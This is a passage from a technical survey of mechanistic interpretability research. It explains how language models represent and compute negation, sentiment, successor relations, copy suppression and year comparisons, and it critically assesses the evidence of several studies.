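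The direction also tracks sentiment outside the template. Tigges and colleagues took web-text tokens with extreme values along the direction and asked GPT-4 to label their sentiment. The labels matched the direction for 78% to 89% of the tokens, depending on the method.

One test of whether a model uses the direction is to patch only the part of the residual stream along it from one review into another of the opposite sentiment. In Pythia-1.4b, patching the best direction in one layer reversed the model's classification for 53.5% of pairs of phrases from real film reviews, compared with 14.8% for the direction from K-means and 0.6% for a random direction. The best method had an advantage because it chose its direction to maximise the effect of patching on the template prompts, but it had not used the real reviews.

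Researchers studied negation by following the sentiment value at the negated word through GPT-2 small's layers. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I am not uncertain", the values at "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain" start out negative and become positive after a few layers. Across 27 examples of negation, the value changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method used to find the sentiment direction. The size of the change varied more between methods.

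This result shows when the sentiment changes but not which components change it. It also comes from a small set of examples and relies on a direction found in the first layer still representing sentiment in the tenth. A word's value may change through the layers even without negation, so running the same words without "not" would show how much of the change "not" causes.

Tigges and colleagues traced a circuit of nine attention heads for the movie prompts. Some heads at the last position read the adjective and verb directly. Other heads copy the sentiment of these words to the second "movie", where later heads read it. Patching only the sentiment direction at the circuit's adjective and verb positions reversed 58.3% of predictions, compared with 97% for patching all directions. But the prompts contain no negation, so the circuit shows how sentiment reaches the output and doesn't show how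 "not" reverses it.

Their best clue about the reversal comes from individual neurons. They looked for neurons whose output vectors point strongly along the sentiment direction, and found several that respond to negation:

- Neuron 1605 in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation.
- Neuron 671 in layer 5 activates on negative words after contractions such as "didn't" and "doesn't".
- Neuron 1237 in layer 6 activates strongly on "but" after "not bad".

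The "not hesitate" neuron receives different input for "I would not hesitate" than for "I would always hesitate". The earlier components calculated to contribute most to this difference were three attention heads and the layer 2 MLP. One of the heads, L1H0, attends from "hesitate" to the previous token if that token is "not", but not if it is "always". It behaves like a previous-token head whose attention depends on what the previous token is.

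This suggests a simple mechanism in which an attention head copies information about "not" to the position of "hesitate", and a neuron responds to the combination and writes along the sentiment direction. It resembles the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, except that the output is sentiment. But the neuron handles only one verb, and a model could have many such neurons without learning a general rule that "not" reverses sentiment. Tigges and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They suspect that MLP layers perform much of the computation, and they leave the full circuit to future research.

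*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (March 2026) used activation patching on the layers and heads of GPT-2 small and found that layers 4 to 6 were the most important for representing negation. Two of the three neurons above are in those layers. However, the study concerns negation in general, so it doesn't identify the rest of the sentiment circuit.

### An MLP layer that multiplies its inputs

If the crucial step happens in an MLP layer, one would like to read it from the layer's weights. The nonlinear function in an ordinary MLP makes this hard, because the effect of one input depends on all the others in a way that the weights alone don't reveal. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a layer without that function. It computes

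$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

where $x$ is the input vector, $W$ and $V$ are weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies the two results entry by entry. A last matrix then converts $g(x)$ into the layer's output. Each entry of $g(x)$ is the product of two weighted sums. If one sum measures negation and the other measures sentiment, their product is the kind of interaction that addition can't provide.

To study one output feature, such as "raise the logits of positive words", Pearce and colleagues combine the weights into a single matrix $Q$. The layer's output for that feature is

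$$x^{\top} Q\, x = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\, x_i\, x_j$$

Each $Q_{ij}$ measures how strongly inputs $i$ and $j$ together affect the feature, and the diagonal entries give the effect of an input paired with itself. The formula is exact, and computing $Q$ requires no example texts. The MLP layers of the language model in this study have no added constants, so they can compute only sums of such products. Products are therefore expected, and the informative result is which pairs of inputs have large weights.

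In models with about 30 million parameters trained on the same data, bilinear layers performed slightly worse than SwiGLU, a type of MLP layer that many current models use. Their loss was 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU. With equal training time, the losses were almost identical. The larger drawback is that the exact formula holds only for bilinear layers, so researchers can't apply it directly to GPT-2 or Llama.

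Converting an existing model might avoid this. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reported preliminary evidence that a little further training can make a pretrained model bilinear. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from TinyLlama-1.1B over 120 million tokens, then trained it on another 280 million. The converted model's loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its original layers and was trained on the same data.

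### The sentiment negation circuit

Pearce and colleagues found their negation circuit in a bilinear transformer with six layers, about 33 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens. They had trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers to express both in terms of recognisable features.

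The circuit produces two output features in layer 4, both of which activate on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The first, labelled "not-good" in the paper, raises the logits of positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice". The second, "not-bad", raises the logits of negative words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Each feature is named after the phrase it helps complete. The two features write in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

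One of the texts that activate "not-good" most strongly is about a girl whose mother tells her to stay away from a ladder "because it was not safe". On the paper's account, the circuit works like this at "not":

1. The story so far has activated input features that raise the logits of negative words.
2. "Not" has activated negation features at the same position.
3. The MLP layer multiplies the two kinds of feature and activates "not-good".
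4. "Not-good" raises the logits of positive words, including "safe".

The weights support the third step. The features for negative sentiment have strong positive interactions with the negation features, but each kind has almost no interaction with itself, so both kinds have to be present. *Bilinear Decomposition* (2024), the group's web summary, describes this as an AND operation followed by a reversal of the sentiment. An input feature for positive sentiment has negative interactions with the negation features, so it lowers "not-good" after a "not".

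The paper first says that the input features plotted as blue squares raise the logits of negative words, but it later calls the same squares positive, which is probably a slip. The appendix supports the first description. Of the 13 input features it lists, six have plainly negative labels, such as "dangerous actions", "a bad turn" and "bad ending", and two more concern failure or inability. Only two have plainly positive labels. That description also fits the algorithm, because a circuit that reverses expectations should predict "safe" after "not" in a story about danger.

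### Two eigenvectors that work like a product

The matrix $Q$ has hundreds of rows and columns, so Pearce and colleagues simplify it with an eigendecomposition. This rewrites the output as a sum of squares:

$$x^{\top} Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector $v_i$ is an input direction, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ determines how strongly the square of the input along that direction raises or lowers the feature. For "not-good", two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest.

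A pair of similar size and opposite sign is what a product looks like in this form. In an idealised case, let $s$ be the strength of negative sentiment in the input, with positive sentiment counting as less than zero, and let $n$ be the strength of negation. Suppose that the two eigenvectors measure $(s+n)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s-n)/\sqrt{2}$. The output is then

$$0.62\,\frac{(s+n)^2}{2} - 0.66\,\frac{(s-n)^2}{2} = 1.28\,sn - 0.02\,s^2 - 0.02\,n^2$$

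The squares nearly cancel and the product of $s$ and $n$ remains.

| Input | $s$ | $n$ | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment and negation | 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Negative sentiment alone | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negation alone | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Positive sentiment and negation | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

Each input alone has little effect on the "not-good" feature, but the two together activate it strongly. In the last row, the output is strongly negative, so "not-good" stays off. A feature in this kind of sparse autoencoder activates only for a positive value, which is presumably why the model's negation appears as two opposite features, with "not-bad" representing the case in the last row.

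The actual eigenvectors fit this picture reasonably well. When Pearce and colleagues plotted the input features against the two eigenvectors, the features formed one cluster for sentiment and another for negation. They compared these clusters with two directions obtained without the autoencoder: the difference between the model's output vectors for "bad" and "good", and the layer's input for a text containing only "not" after the start marker. Each direction lined up with the matching cluster. This agreement matters because labels for autoencoder features can be unreliable.

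Two eigenvectors reproduce the feature only partly. Their combined output has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation overall, and 0.76 when the feature is active. Squared, these correlations mean that a straight-line fit would account for about 44% of the variation overall and 58% when the feature is active. The other eigenvectors also contribute, but the paper doesn't describe what they do.

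The negation feature isn't unusual in being nearly two-dimensional. Across three bilinear models, the largest with 335 million parameters, most output features had a correlation above 0.75, when active, with approximations built from their top two eigenvectors. Nobody has checked whether the other features follow algorithms that are as easy to name.

The correlation also depends on the autoencoder. In the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, even though its reconstruction error hardly changed. Some of what the two eigenvectors miss may therefore come from imperfect features rather than a more complicated mechanism in the layer.

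### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Pearce and colleagues say they "cherry-pick" this circuit. It demonstrates that someone can read a negation algorithm from a layer's weights, but not how often the search for one succeeds.

They also report no ablation or patching of the circuit. They did intervene in an image classifier, using eigenvectors derived from its weights to build patterns that made it misread handwritten digits. For the negation circuit, the formula establishes how the layer computes its output, and the correlations measure how well a simple approximation tracks it. Neither establishes how much the model's prediction of "safe" depends on the feature. Later layers could compensate if the feature were removed, or other features in the same layer could contribute most to the prediction.

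A direct test would subtract the contribution of the two eigenvectors at "not" and measure the logit of "safe" minus the logit of "dangerous". If the circuit matters, this difference should fall after "not" in frightening stories and change little where there is no negation. Subtracting the same amount along a random direction would be a control.

The circuit also handles only one part of negation. It acts at "not", before the model has read the next word, and reverses the sentiment that the story has led the model to predict. It doesn't compute the sentiment of the finished phrase "not safe", which has to happen at "safe" or later. The recurrent network does this when it reads "good" after "not" has changed its state, and in GPT-2 small the sentiment value changes at the negated word. A model could predict "safe" correctly and still treat the ladder as safe in the next sentence.

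## How do larger language models process "not"?

Reversing a sentiment is an easy case of negation because "good" and "bad" are opposites, whereas "amphibian" has no opposite. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model has to find an animal outside that group, such as "dog", and neither "not" nor "amphibian" suggests "dog" on its own.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, published in May 2026, Zhou and colleagues compare two ways a model could name an animal that is not an amphibian. Under suppression, the model raises the logits of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under construction, it builds a single vector for "not an amphibian", which, together with "animal", raises the logits of answers such as "dog". Earlier circuit research favoured suppression, since some models contain copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of tokens they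 attend to. Zhou and colleagues interpret the neuroscience of negation as favouring construction.

They wrote 162 questions on subjects such as animals, countries, materials and software, half by hand and half with GPT-4. Each question appears in four wordings, which gives 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair has the general form "X that is not Y is", and the other replaces "not" with "indeed". Each pair comes with two answers, such as "dog" for the negated prompt and "frog" for the positive one.

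### The route through Llama-3.1-8B

Zhou and colleagues tested six models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and traced the mechanism in two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama, which has 32 layers, they describe three steps:

1. Early attention layers move information about "not" to the position of "amphibian".
2. Attention around layer 14 carries a vector for "not an amphibian" to the end of the prompt.
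3. MLP layers between about 17 and 25 raise the logits of answers that match this vector.

The evidence for the first step comes from a probe. Zhou and colleagues reduced the residual stream at the last token of Y, the negated phrase, to two dimensions and fitted a linear classifier to separate negated prompts from positive ones. By layer 4, the classifier was close to perfect on held-out prompts. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the information there. In the plots, the state for "not Y" appears to be roughly the state for Y plus a constant vector for "not". If so, the model has information about both at the same token but hasn't yet combined it.

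For the second step, Zhou and colleagues used an ablation called attention sinking. It lets the last position attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker with no content, so the attention heads there can't bring in information from the rest of the prompt. The ablation is fairly gentle, because the last position in Llama already gives those two tokens 79.5% of its attention on average. When they applied it to a few neighbouring layers at a time, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply around layer 14.

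Path patching identified the same layers. In this test, the researchers replaced the attention output at the last position with the output from the positive prompt and counted how often a correct preference for "dog" became a preference for "frog". Both tests show that attention in these layers matters, but not that the important information comes from the position of "amphibian", because attention sinking blocks every earlier token at once and patching replaces the whole attention output.

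### What the attention output contains

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what layer 14 sends to the last position. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's final matrix and lists the tokens whose logits the vector raises or lowers most. The attention output raised the logit of "solid" when Y was "gas", "America" when Y was "in Asia", and "inland" when Y was "located near the ocean".

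Zhou and colleagues then used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to search the dataset for such cases. For each negated prompt, it received the ten tokens that each attention layer between 10 and 18 raised most strongly, and it marked any related to "not Y". It found at least one in more than 80% of prompts. When given the most strongly lowered tokens instead, it found words related to Y in more than 30% of prompts, such as "Europeans" and "european" for Y = "Europe". Both counts were highest at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model they studied uses both methods but relies more on construction.

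The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The annotator had 90 chances per prompt to find a related word, ten tokens in each of nine layers, and far more words are related to "not gas" than to "gas". This procedure would probably find more construction than suppression even if the two were equally strong. The instructions included a rule to ignore weak connections, but their worked example accepted "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable" because it could relate to something that doesn't decompose. A useful control would be to give the annotator the same tokens with a Y from a different prompt. The peak at layer 14 is more convincing than the total, because chance matches would probably not cluster in the layers that the ablation had picked out.

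The evidence for the third step comes from fewer examples. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much each MLP layer contributes to the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. They looked for layers that contributed more on the negated prompt than on the positive prompt, and more than when attention sinking blocked the signal. They then split the outputs of these layers into SAE features and inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts. They found interpretable features for only eight prompts, 13 features in all. In the other cases, the features made no sense or the effect came from the part of the output that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

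One of the 13 features, in layer 21, raises "Windows" and ".exe" for "operating systems that are not open source". Another raises "metal" and "silver" for materials that are not gases at room temperature. Judging by these tokens, the features represent Windows and metal, not anything specific to negation. This fits the claim that the combination happens earlier and that later MLP layers only look up matching answers.

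### Why the models still answer "frog"

Llama has this machinery but prefers the wrong answer on about half of the negated prompts. Zhou and colleagues measured its performance in two ways, both based on the logit difference

$$\Delta = \text{logit(“dog”)} - \text{logit(“frog”)}$$

Accuracy on negated prompts is the share of those prompts with $\Delta$ above zero. Sensitivity is the share of pairs for which $\Delta$ is higher on the negated prompt than on the positive one. Suppose $\Delta$ is −6 after "indeed an amphibian" and −1 after "not an amphibian". The pair counts towards sensitivity because $\Delta$ has moved 5 points towards "dog", but the answer is wrong because "frog" is still ahead.

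Llama's sensitivity is 97.4%, while its accuracy is 50.5% on negated prompts and 95.2% on positive ones. The other five models show the same gap. Chance would give a sensitivity of 50%, so Llama responds consistently to the wording. Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, though, because it counts any shift in the right direction within a pair of prompts, however small, and some of the shift could come from "indeed" making "frog" more likely in the positive prompt.

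Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention in later layers. They propose that shortcut attention heads promote "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contains "not". When they applied attention sinking from layer 17 onward, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, while accuracy on positive prompts stayed close to its original level. The same treatment brought accuracy on negated prompts to between 64.2% and 68.7% in the other models.

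The experiment disables all the heads in those layers together, so it implicates late attention as a whole but doesn't identify which heads produce the shortcut. Zhou and colleagues also chose the starting layer that gave the highest accuracy on the same prompts, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it would on new prompts. Even with the heads disabled, about a third of the answers are still wrong.

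The accuracy of saved copies of OLMo-2 from different stages of training is evidence that the model is not simply guessing when it scores near 50%. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped steeply early in training and then partly recovered, whereas a model that guessed would have stayed near 50%. One would expect this drop if the model learned to associate "amphibian" with "frog" before it learned to override that association.

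### Excluding a known answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) explain the errors differently in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They use questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where the correct answer is something other than a known fact. They built 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing benchmarks, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" as the negation.

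When "not" was added to questions that a model had answered correctly, the eight tested models repeated their answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%, so the problem isn't limited to small or old models. The questions are strange, though, and a model might treat "not" as a typing error. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always gave another of the right type, such as a different city.

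In Gemma 3-12B, information about the negation reaches the end of the prompt in two steps. Attention in layers 8 to 11 carries it to the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of", and attention in layers 22 to 25 carries it from there to the last position. The direct path from "not" to the last position has little effect. At the last position, negation shifts the residual stream in a similar direction across all kinds of questions. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

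Yoon and colleagues found three changes in the layers that follow:

- Some heads attend less to "Spain". Head 13 in layer 31, for example, normally retrieves the original answer, and its attention to such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model answered correctly.
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and support cities in general.
- A set of MLP neurons raises one favoured city, such as "Paris".

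The first change resembles suppression, but the model retrieves less of the original answer rather than directly lowering its logit. The two accounts conflict over the third change. If the model constructed a vector for "not Madrid", that vector should change with the city it excludes. Yoon and colleagues found that the neurons promote similar candidates whatever the original answer was, so they act more like a default for each type of answer.

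Such a default also explains why the model often fails to change its answer when the question excludes the favoured one, because it has no better answer to switch to. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in only 34.2% of these cases, compared with 53.2% of the others.

The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because "an animal that is not an amphibian" describes a group and "not the capital of Spain" excludes a single item. But the default raises doubt about the evidence for construction. If a model defaulted to "solid" as a state of matter, its attention output would raise "solid" for both "not gas" and "not liquid". An annotator who saw only one of these prompts would count it as construction. Keeping the category fixed and changing the excluded item would separate the two explanations.

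Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to a separate shortcut that overrides a working negation mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. In Gemma's failed cases, head 13's attention to the original answer's source still fell, but only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the change in the selected MLP neurons made the model drop the repeated answer in 41% of the failed cases, while removing the information the selected heads carried from words like "Spain" did so in only 5%. Failures were more common when the model had been more confident of the original answer.

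These results could describe the same competition between retrieval and correction. Late attention heads retrieve "Madrid", so disabling late attention would remove the support that the correction is too weak to overcome. Both groups worked with versions of Llama 3.1-8B, so it would be a good model for a direct comparison.

### A negation direction that works across languages

Translation tests negation differently, because the model has to keep the negation rather than find an alternative answer. English puts "not" after "is", French usually puts "ne" and "pas" on either side of the verb, and Vietnamese puts "không" before the verb. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) asked in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* whether models use a common internal signal for negation despite these differences.

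They generated 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". From 150 pairs in a language, they calculated a negation direction:

$$d = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\left(h_i^{\text{neg}} - h_i^{\text{pos}}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{\text{neg}}$ and $h_i^{\text{pos}}$ are the residual stream vectors at the negated word, such as "finish", and at the same word in the positive sentence. They added $\alpha d$ to the stream in one layer, at every token of a new sentence, while the model translated it. A positive $\alpha$ should add negation to the translation and a negative $\alpha$ should remove it. They used another 100 pairs to choose the layer and the size of $\alpha$, and kept the last 100 for the test.

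They also tried single SAE features. They selected the features that were more active in negated English sentences, tested them one at a time, and kept the best one for each of three models.

The flip rate is the share of translations in which the negation appears or disappears as intended. A translation counts only if it is in the right language, isn't garbled and keeps the rest of the content. Nguyen and colleagues leave out sentences whose normal translation already got the negation wrong. The table gives the flip rates for adding and removing negation, in percent:

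| Model | Source language | Direction: add / remove | One SAE feature: add / remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | English | 98.0 / 88.0 | 96.0 / 91.0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Vietnamese | 83.0 / 95.9 | 91.0 / 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English | 98.0 / 93.0 | 97.0 / 95.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Vietnamese | 97.0 / 93.9 | 93.0 / 93.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | English | 94.9 / 91.0 | 83.8 / 91.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Vietnamese | 86.0 / 74.5 | 72.0 / 57.1 |

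The directions in the table come from the same language as the test sentences, while each SAE feature comes from English alone. Random directions of the same length never added negation and removed it in at most 8% of cases, so simply disturbing the model doesn't explain the effect.

The directions also transfer between languages. Across all six models in the study, the English direction added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99%. In three of those models, it also had flip rates of at least 85% in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to choose it. The directions from different languages are similar but not identical, with cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82. In two of the Gemma models, the raw similarity averaged about 0.96, but most of that came from a single very large dimension with almost no effect on negation. Nguyen and colleagues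 removed that dimension before comparing the directions.

On 216 longer sentences from an existing translation dataset, the English direction still worked well in Gemma 3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. It was less reliable in Llama, where it added negation to only 58% of the Vietnamese sentences. A language model judged these translations. Human annotators checked its judgments of Gemma's output and found 106 wrong acceptances and 3 wrong rejections out of 1,728.

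The signal also extends to negative words other than "not". The models translated some Chinese sentences into English using words such as "unwilling" or "dissatisfied". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 30 of 44 such cases. For example, one model changed "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion" to "We want to participate in the discussion".

### Controlling negation and computing it

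These experiments are good evidence that later layers respond to a shared signal for negation. They don't identify a circuit, because the researchers supply the signal themselves and don't trace which components normally write it, read it or combine it with the negated word.

Adding a direction can't combine "not" with the word it negates, because it shifts "happy" and "sad" by the same vector. A bag of words fails for the same reason. Much of this problem doesn't show up in translation, because a negated sentence usually needs a negation marker whatever its verb is, so the model can often pass the signal along without working out what "not happy" implies. The intervention also doesn't show how the model decides which words "not" applies to, since the researchers choose the tokens that receive the direction.

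The SAE features also differ between models. Gemma's feature is active mainly on negation markers, Llama's on words in negated contexts, and Qwen's on both. The features could belong to different stages of the process and still have the same effect on the translation.

Nguyen and colleagues could detect negation with probes over a much wider range of layers than those where adding the direction worked well, which is a reason for caution about the layer 4 result in Llama. But when they added a layer's ten best SAE features together, only layers 4 and 13 in Llama had a strong effect. These are close to the layers where Zhou and colleagues could first read "not" and where attention mattered most. The match could be a coincidence, and the two studies used different versions of the model.

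Pearce and colleagues describe the crucial step more specifically in their small sentiment circuit, where one MLP layer computes an AND-like product of negation and sentiment. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues show such a computation in a larger model. If the account of Llama is right, the combination happens somewhere between the early layers, where "not" and Y seem to be just added, and the attention output around layer 14. One could locate it by subtracting the state for "gas" from the state for "not gas", subtracting the state for "in Asia" from the state for "not in Asia", and comparing the two differences layer by layer. A plain sum would make the differences equal, so the layer where they begin to diverge is where "not" starts to interact with the word it negates.

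The heads that bring "not" to Y are also unknown. A previous-token head could do it in "not amphibians", where the two words are adjacent. In "not an amphibian", the same head would read "an", so the information would have to move in two steps, or a different head would have to attend to "not" directly. Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, has its strongest previous-token head in layer 0, which is early enough to contribute. Ablating the previous-token heads and repeating the probe at layer 4 would test whether they help bring "not" to Y.

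Other studies from 2026 name heads involved in negation but don't fill this gap. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* identifies two heads in GPT-2 small, L5H11 and L4H4, whose outputs at the end of a prompt affect its measure of sensitivity to negation. The effect barely carries over to natural text, where ablating eight selected heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, whereas the score rose on template sentences. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* finds heads in the middle and late layers of GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B that help with tasks such as picking out the negation word in a sentence. It uses the function-vector method, so these heads probably represent the task rather than the meaning of "not".

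None of this recent work on larger models tests negated sentiment directly. The closest case is in the translation study, where removing negation turns "He is not happy with the price" into "He is happy with the price". The study checks the polarity of the translated sentence but doesn't test whether the model then treats the customer as satisfied.

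## Which other small algorithms have been found?

Researchers have traced some behaviours more completely than negation. A single attention head is responsible for much of the behaviour in two cases, counting up by one and avoiding a repeated word. The other four involve several layers: completing a range of years, choosing between "her" and "his", closing a bracket, and closing a quotation. The quotation circuit is the simplest of the six, but it comes from a model trained to be easy to interpret.

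### Counting up by one

A successor head turns an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads of this kind in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. They looked most closely at L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B. In a list whose last number is "6", it works like this:

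1. The first MLP layer turns the embedding of "6" into a vector that encodes its place in the series.
2. At the point where the next number is due, L12H0 attends to the "6".
3. Its OV circuit writes a vector that raises the logit of "7".

The weights provide evidence for the first and third steps. Gould and colleagues multiplied out

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

which, read from right to left, embeds every token, applies the first MLP layer and the head's OV circuit, and converts the result into logits. This gives a table like the ones Elhage and colleagues read from their small models, with an MLP layer added. It shows what the head writes when it attends to "6", but not how its QK circuit finds the "6" in a page of text.

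They used the table to score every head on eight series: numbers up to 200, number words, words like "first", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. A head passes on "Monday" if it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of all the tokens. The test is fairly lenient because "Tuesday" is compared with only six other words, but few heads come close to passing. L12H0 scores eight times as high as the next-best head in its model, and GPT-2 Large has no successor head.

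One head can handle so many series because they partly share a representation in the model. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP layer and found features that correspond to the last digit of a number, which they call mod-10 features. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February" and "second". With these features, the head needs only ten rules for last digits, such as "2 leads to 3", though it must get the tens digit from somewhere else.

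A probe trained only on numbers was tested on 102 other tokens, including months, number words and Roman numerals. For 94 of them, it recovered the last digit of the item's place in its series. To test whether the head uses the features, the researchers took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5, added the feature for 7 and applied the head's weights. The head then favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

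Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed. Changing the last digit of 35 from 5 to 3, for example, pushed the head's answer into the forties. This happens because the head's weights are biased towards items later in the series. The mod-10 features don't have this bias, so the head must also use other information about size. The features couldn't steer days or letters at all, and the probe's eight errors included Friday, Saturday and Sunday. The simple account therefore works best for numbers, and it explains the standard example of a successor head, "Monday" to "Tuesday", worse than most other cases.

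L12H0 also has other functions. In 128 random texts, Gould and colleagues removed the head's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much worse the predictions became. Only 38.2% of the head's benefit came from continuing a series. It also helps with acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". Another 28.7% of the benefit fitted none of their categories. Later work similarly found that L1H1, the previous-token head, also attends to syntax boundaries.

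When a text does require counting, L12H0 seems to be the main component. Gould and colleagues collected 64 prompts from real documents that continue a numbered list or a series of citations. In all 64, L12H0 contributed more than any other head to the logit of the correct answer. This doesn't show that the model would fail without it, because the test left the outputs of all later components unchanged.

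### Avoiding a word that has already appeared

Words tend to recur in a text, so models learn to copy earlier words forward, and they sometimes overdo it. After "All's fair in love and", the early and middle layers of GPT-2 small predict "love". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that one head, L10H7, corrects such errors in three steps:

1. Earlier components raise the logit of "love", which is already in the text.
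2. L10H7 attends from "and" to the earlier "love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

L10H7 compares earlier tokens with the one the model is about to predict, whereas an induction head compares them with the current token. L10H7 can do this because the residual stream already contains the prediction.

McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of the head against the whole vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, a query representing the prediction of that token gives its highest attention score to the key for the same token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token is among the ten whose logits fall most when the head attends to it. The match between query and key was much weaker when the researchers used the current token for the query instead of a prediction. This suggests that the head does not simply attend to tokens that resemble the current one,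 which was possible because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits.

They then measured how much of the head's effect this account covers. They replaced L10H7 with a restricted version that could only suppress copies. It kept the head's output from an earlier token only if that token was among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly, and it kept only the part of the output that lowered that token's own logit. Averages replaced everything else. The share explained is

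$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

where each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the model's original predictions, first with the restricted head and then with the head's direct effect removed. The result was 76.9%. In other words, the restricted head leaves the predictions only 23.1% as far from the original as removing the head does.

This evidence is unusually broad because it comes from ordinary web text rather than a template. Most of the loss came from restricting the head's output, which on its own left 81.1% of the effect, while restricting only its attention left 95.2%. The account covered more of the effect, 88.1%, in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most.

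The restricted version still uses the real head's attention weights for the tokens it keeps, so the strength of the suppression is not predicted. The 76.9% therefore doesn't measure how well the researchers can predict the head's behaviour from its weights. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or by how much. They recovered less of the effect when they tried to build the queries from the predicted tokens alone.

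The result explained why L10H7 had seemed to work against the right answer in some narrow tasks from earlier circuit research. The right answer in those tasks was a name from earlier in the prompt, so a head that suppresses repeated words would always look harmful. On ordinary text, the head lowers the model's loss. It also makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, since removing its direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

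Copy suppression also makes ablation results harder to interpret. If a researcher removes the heads that copy a name to the output, L10H7 suppresses the name less, so the name's logit drops by less than expected. On the name-completion task, L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of this compensation.

McDougall and colleagues also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models, but they didn't work out the mechanism in those models. Later findings are consistent with other models having such heads. Two of the matching heads in Şahin and colleagues' model suppress the repeated token, as L10H7 does on random sequences, and Zhou and colleagues saw some suppression after "not" in Llama-3.1-8B. Neither study repeats the measurement behind the 76.9% figure, so that figure still describes only one head in one small model.

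### Completing a range of years

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied this task in GPT-2 small. They varied the noun, the century and the start year, and measured

$$\sum_{y > s} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

where $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit continuation $y$. A model that always gave a later year would score 100%. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

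To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with prompts in which the start year ended in "01". A component that normally raises every year above 32 would then raise every year above 01, including wrong answers such as 15. This exposed seven attention heads and four MLP layers, which work in sequence:

1. Heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the end of the prompt to "32" and copy it there.
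2. MLP layer 8 processes the copied year, mainly for the benefit of the later MLP layers.
3. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above 32.
4. MLP layer 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after the start, which keeps the war from lasting too long.

The comparison takes place in the MLP layers, and no single neuron there can do it. A neuron adds a fixed pattern $w_k(y)$ to the logits, and the start year affects only the strength $a_k(s)$ with which it does so:

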